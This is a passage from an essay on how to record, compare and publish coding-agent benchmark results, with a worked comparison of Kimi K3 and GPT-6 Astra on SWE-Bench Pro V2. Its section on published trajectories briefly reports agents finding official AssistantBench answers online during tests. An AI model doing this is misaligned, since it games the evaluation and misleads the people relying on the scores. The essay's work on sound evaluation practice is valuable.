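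The model's host matters because the weights served under a model's name can change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies swapped a model's weights without notice. Services that route requests to several hosts could also, by default, supply copies at different numerical precision, which can affect the model's output. The International Network recommends running a few tasks first and investigating if the results are far from the developer's published scores.

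The record should include token counts as well as dollar costs because prices can change a lot. OpenAI, for example, cut the price of o3 by 80% after its release. The choice of unit can also change which model looks efficient. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 offered one of the best trade-offs between accuracy and cost on one of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in dollars, but on three when they measured it in tokens.

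Testers should not have to fill in the record by hand, because the evaluation harness already has most of these settings when a run starts. It could write them to a file, with one permitted spelling for each model and scaffold name. The International Network also recommends recording the exact version of the evaluation code and labeling each run as debugging, development or final. If testers list all their final runs, readers can see whether the published score is the only one or the best of several.

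### A worked comparison: Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra

In their October 2026 results for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues list the open-weight Kimi K3 in mini-SWE-agent at 97.5% (95% interval 96.0% to 98.5%) and the proprietary GPT-6 Astra in Codex at 96.9% (95.2% to 98.0%). The intervals overlap and the scaffolds differ, so these scores alone don't show that an open-weight model has overtaken one of OpenAI's best.

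Their paper reports more than most, so a reader can fill in much of the record:

| Condition | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All 642 | All 642 | Yes |
| Evaluation harness | Harbor 0.22.0 | Harbor 0.22.0 | Yes |
| Time limit | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | Yes |
| Network | Model only | Model only, Codex's web search off | Yes |
| Scaffold | Mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 | Codex 0.155.1 | No |
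| Reasoning effort | Max | High | No |
| Grading | Clean container, or possibly the agent's own | Clean container | Unknown |
| Second try after a timeout or crash | Possibly | Not stated | Unknown |
| Sampling, memory, exact model snapshot | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| Memorized fixes | Not tested | Not tested | Unknown |
| Cost | 2.6 million tokens per solved task | $2.30 per task | Not comparable |

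The two rows on grading and second tries need explanation. Dan and colleagues state that they graded the main results in clean containers. But Kimi K3's result in the main table exactly matches its mini-SWE-agent result in their separate scaffold study, both on all 642 tasks and on the 51-task Hard subset. The same is true of GLM-5.3 and Inkling, so the main table probably reuses those runs. In the scaffold study, they graded each attempt in the agent's own container. If an attempt timed out or crashed without passing, they ran it once more and counted the second result. Kimi K3 may therefore have had some second chances that GPT-6 Astra did not. The released files include grades from both kinds of container, so readers can at least check how the choice of container affected the grades.

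Even if every condition had matched, the gap would be too small to rank the systems. The percentages correspond to 626 and 622 tasks, a difference of four, but a gap between single runs must be at least six tasks to be significant.

The totals also limit how far apart the systems could be. Kimi K3 failed 16 tasks and GPT-6 Astra failed 20, so at most 36 tasks can be discordant (solved by only one of them). With all 36, the 95% interval for the gap is widest:

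0.6 ± 1.96 × √36 ÷ 642 = 0.6 ± 1.8 percentage points

Kimi K3 could therefore be from 1.2 points worse to about 2.5 points better. The task-level results would give the actual number of discordant tasks and probably a narrower interval.

The unmatched conditions could also reverse the order. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in the scaffold Pi, which would put it behind GPT-6 Astra. Astra ran at high effort, although Dan and colleagues ran other OpenAI models at extra high, and the results don't show whether more effort would have helped it. The order does reverse on the Hard subset, where GPT-6 Astra solved 46 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 45, but a one-task gap isn't evidence of a difference either.

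These results show at most that both systems resolved about 97% of the repaired public tasks within 50 minutes and without internet access. The benchmark can't show which is better. A buyer who had decided in advance that differences under 3 points don't matter could treat the two as practically equal on this test, if chance were the only source of error. An open-weight model in a simple open-source scaffold did as well as a leading commercial product, which is notable. But the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 is the better model, or that open-weight models have caught up on harder or private work. Memorized fixes could have helped either system.

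Running GPT-6 Astra in mini-SWE-agent, with several attempts by each model, would compare the models more fairly. The scores might still be tied, because both systems fail so few tasks. Harder tasks would be more likely to show a difference between them.

### Laying out a leaderboard

A leaderboard could prevent much of this confusion with one table for models in a reference scaffold and another for models in their native scaffolds. If Dan and colleagues split their table this way, five of their eleven systems would go in the mini-SWE-agent table, with scores from 87.2% to 97.5%. The other six would go in the native table, with scores from 92.4% to 99.4%. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, now listed one above the other, would be in separate tables.

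But no model would appear in both tables, so readers could not tell how much of the difference between the tables comes from the scaffolds. Bulut suggests running every new model in a reference scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold. A single run of GPT-6 Astra in mini-SWE-agent would give the two tables one model in common. At the $2.30 per task it cost in Codex, the run would cost about $1,500.

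Within each table, tiers are better than ranks, as long as the maintainers state the rule that defines them. Sorting the entries in a tier by cost per task would give buyers useful information without suggesting that the first entry is the most capable. Vats and Golev would also list the average number of turns in which the agent neither edits a file nor runs a new command. A person supervising the agent has to wait through those turns and may need to read them.

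Readers also need to know how far the maintainers have checked a score. Princeton HAL marks results that its own team has reproduced as "Verified". Four labels would cover the common cases:

| Label | What the maintainers have done |
|---|---|
| Copied | Taken the score from another publication |
| Self-reported | Received the score and a complete record from the developer |
| Regraded | Run the hidden tests on the developer's saved patches |
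| Rerun | Run the system themselves |

Only a rerun confirms that the system produced its patches under the stated conditions. Copied scores should link to the original, and it is best to leave them out of the tiers because they usually lack task-level results.

To show uncertainty, the Princeton HAL leaderboard gives the lowest and highest scores for agents with several runs. That range tends to widen with more runs, so the score of an agent tested many times can look less certain than the score of one tested twice. A confidence interval avoids this problem. Where testers have tried several effort levels, a curve of score against cost is more useful than one point per model. Senior SWE-Bench now shows such curves for its top models.

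### Cost and shorter tests

The main objection to these standards is their cost, which comes mainly from repeated runs. Most of the record costs almost nothing to produce, because it only requires saving existing settings and results. But at $2.30 per task, one run of GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro V2 costs about $1,500, and five cost about $7,400. University groups and small companies may not be able to pay that for every model.

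Adaptive testing can reduce the cost of evaluation. Bulut's method uses earlier leaderboard results to estimate each task's difficulty. A new system starts with a task of medium difficulty, and the next task is harder if it succeeds or easier if it fails. The program always picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the system's ability, because a task the system has an even chance of solving provides the most information about that ability.

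Bulut simulated this on SWE-bench Verified with the stored results of systems he had left out when estimating the difficulties:

| Tasks attempted | Correlation with the full test, adaptive | Correlation with the full test, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The resolve rate predicted from 25 adaptively chosen tasks was off by 3.2 points on average, compared with 7.0 points for the raw share solved among 25 random tasks. Testing 25 tasks instead of 500 cuts attempts by 95%, but the cost may fall by less if the chosen tasks are harder and take longer.

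The correlation of 0.98 sounds more precise than it is. The systems in Bulut's data scored from 0.4% to 79.2%, and even a rough test can put such different systems in nearly the right order. In his equation, a task that a system solves with probability *p* contributes information of p × (1 − p), which is at most 0.25. The standard error of the ability estimate is therefore at least about:

1 ÷ √(25 × 0.25) = 0.4 logits

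The median standard error on all 500 tasks was 0.14. After 25 tasks each, two systems would have to be about 1.1 logits apart to differ significantly, which is enough to raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to 75%. The top eight entries on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 were much closer than that. Their scores spanned 2.8 points, which is less than an average error of 3.2 points.

Short adaptive tests are therefore good for roughly placing a new system or deciding which systems deserve a full run, but they can't show which of the leading systems is better. They also rely on tasks being about equally hard for everyone, relative to ability, so a system that has memorized a few hard fixes could get too high an estimate. A score from such a test should be labeled separately, with the number of tasks and the source of the difficulty estimates. The method also needs other testers' task-level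 results, which is another reason to publish them.

### Trade secrets

Companies can report most fields of a full record, such as the scaffold's version number, the effort level, the memory limit and the number of attempts, while revealing little to competitors about how their products work. Prompts and full trajectories are more sensitive, because competitors could copy the scaffold or train their own models on the output.

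A company can still have this material checked by letting an outside tester run the system, read the full logs in confidence, and publish the score with the fields that aren't secret. Parts of this already exist. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it tests all models in a uniform setup. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a program that tests models on data they could not have seen, though it begins with models that process images and text rather than with coding agents.

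When a check is confidential, readers have to trust the tester, so the tester should disclose who paid for the work and whether the company could stop publication. A company that refuses both public and confidential checks can still publish its score, but the score should keep its "self-reported" label.

### Settings that understate a model

Standard settings can make a good model look weak. Princeton University's team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, in a scaffold built for that benchmark. The model did far better in a newer scaffold that uses Claude Code, especially after the team fixed some grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved. General-purpose scaffolds can also make a model look weaker than it is. Kapoor and colleagues found that SWE-agent beat their general scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons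 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified.

This is a strong argument against publishing only reference-scaffold scores, but it doesn't justify dropping them. A developer who thinks the standard setup is unfair can submit a second score from its own scaffold, using the same tasks, grading and network rules. The record should then include how much the developer tuned that scaffold and on which tasks.

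The International Network advises testers to tune on one part of a benchmark and report the score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This prevents overfitting but leaves few tasks for comparing systems. A 20% share of SWE-bench Verified is 100 tasks, which raises the standard error of an 80% score from 1.8 points to 4.0. On an 89-task benchmark, only about 18 tasks would remain. For coding agents, tuning on tasks from outside the benchmark is better because it leaves the whole benchmark for the final score.

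### Published trajectories and future training data

Publishing more evidence can damage the benchmark, because a later model may train on the trajectories or find them online during a test. Kapoor and colleagues saw eight attempts at AssistantBench, a web-research benchmark, in which agents found the official answers on the dataset site Hugging Face or in papers. Kapoor and colleagues also publish their own logs on Hugging Face. Dan and colleagues are releasing 5,778 trajectories from their scaffold study, most of them from successful attempts.

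The risk added by publishing trajectories depends on whether the solutions were already public. The human-written fixes for SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks have been on GitHub for years, so publishing trajectories for those tasks makes an existing problem somewhat worse. For private tasks, a single published trajectory could reveal a solution that no model has seen.

Maintainers who rotate a benchmark's tasks could publish trajectories for tasks that no longer count toward the leaderboard, which would let outsiders inspect old results without exposing current answers. Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* describes a benchmark whose official leaderboard uses only private tasks. About every six months, some of them become public and older public tasks retire. But each rotation changes the test, so older systems have to attempt the new tasks before anyone can compare them with newer ones.

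Until a private task is retired, maintainers can show its trajectories to auditors in confidence. They can immediately publish the pass or fail result for every attempt under a neutral task ID. These results are enough for a paired test and contain no code for a model to learn.
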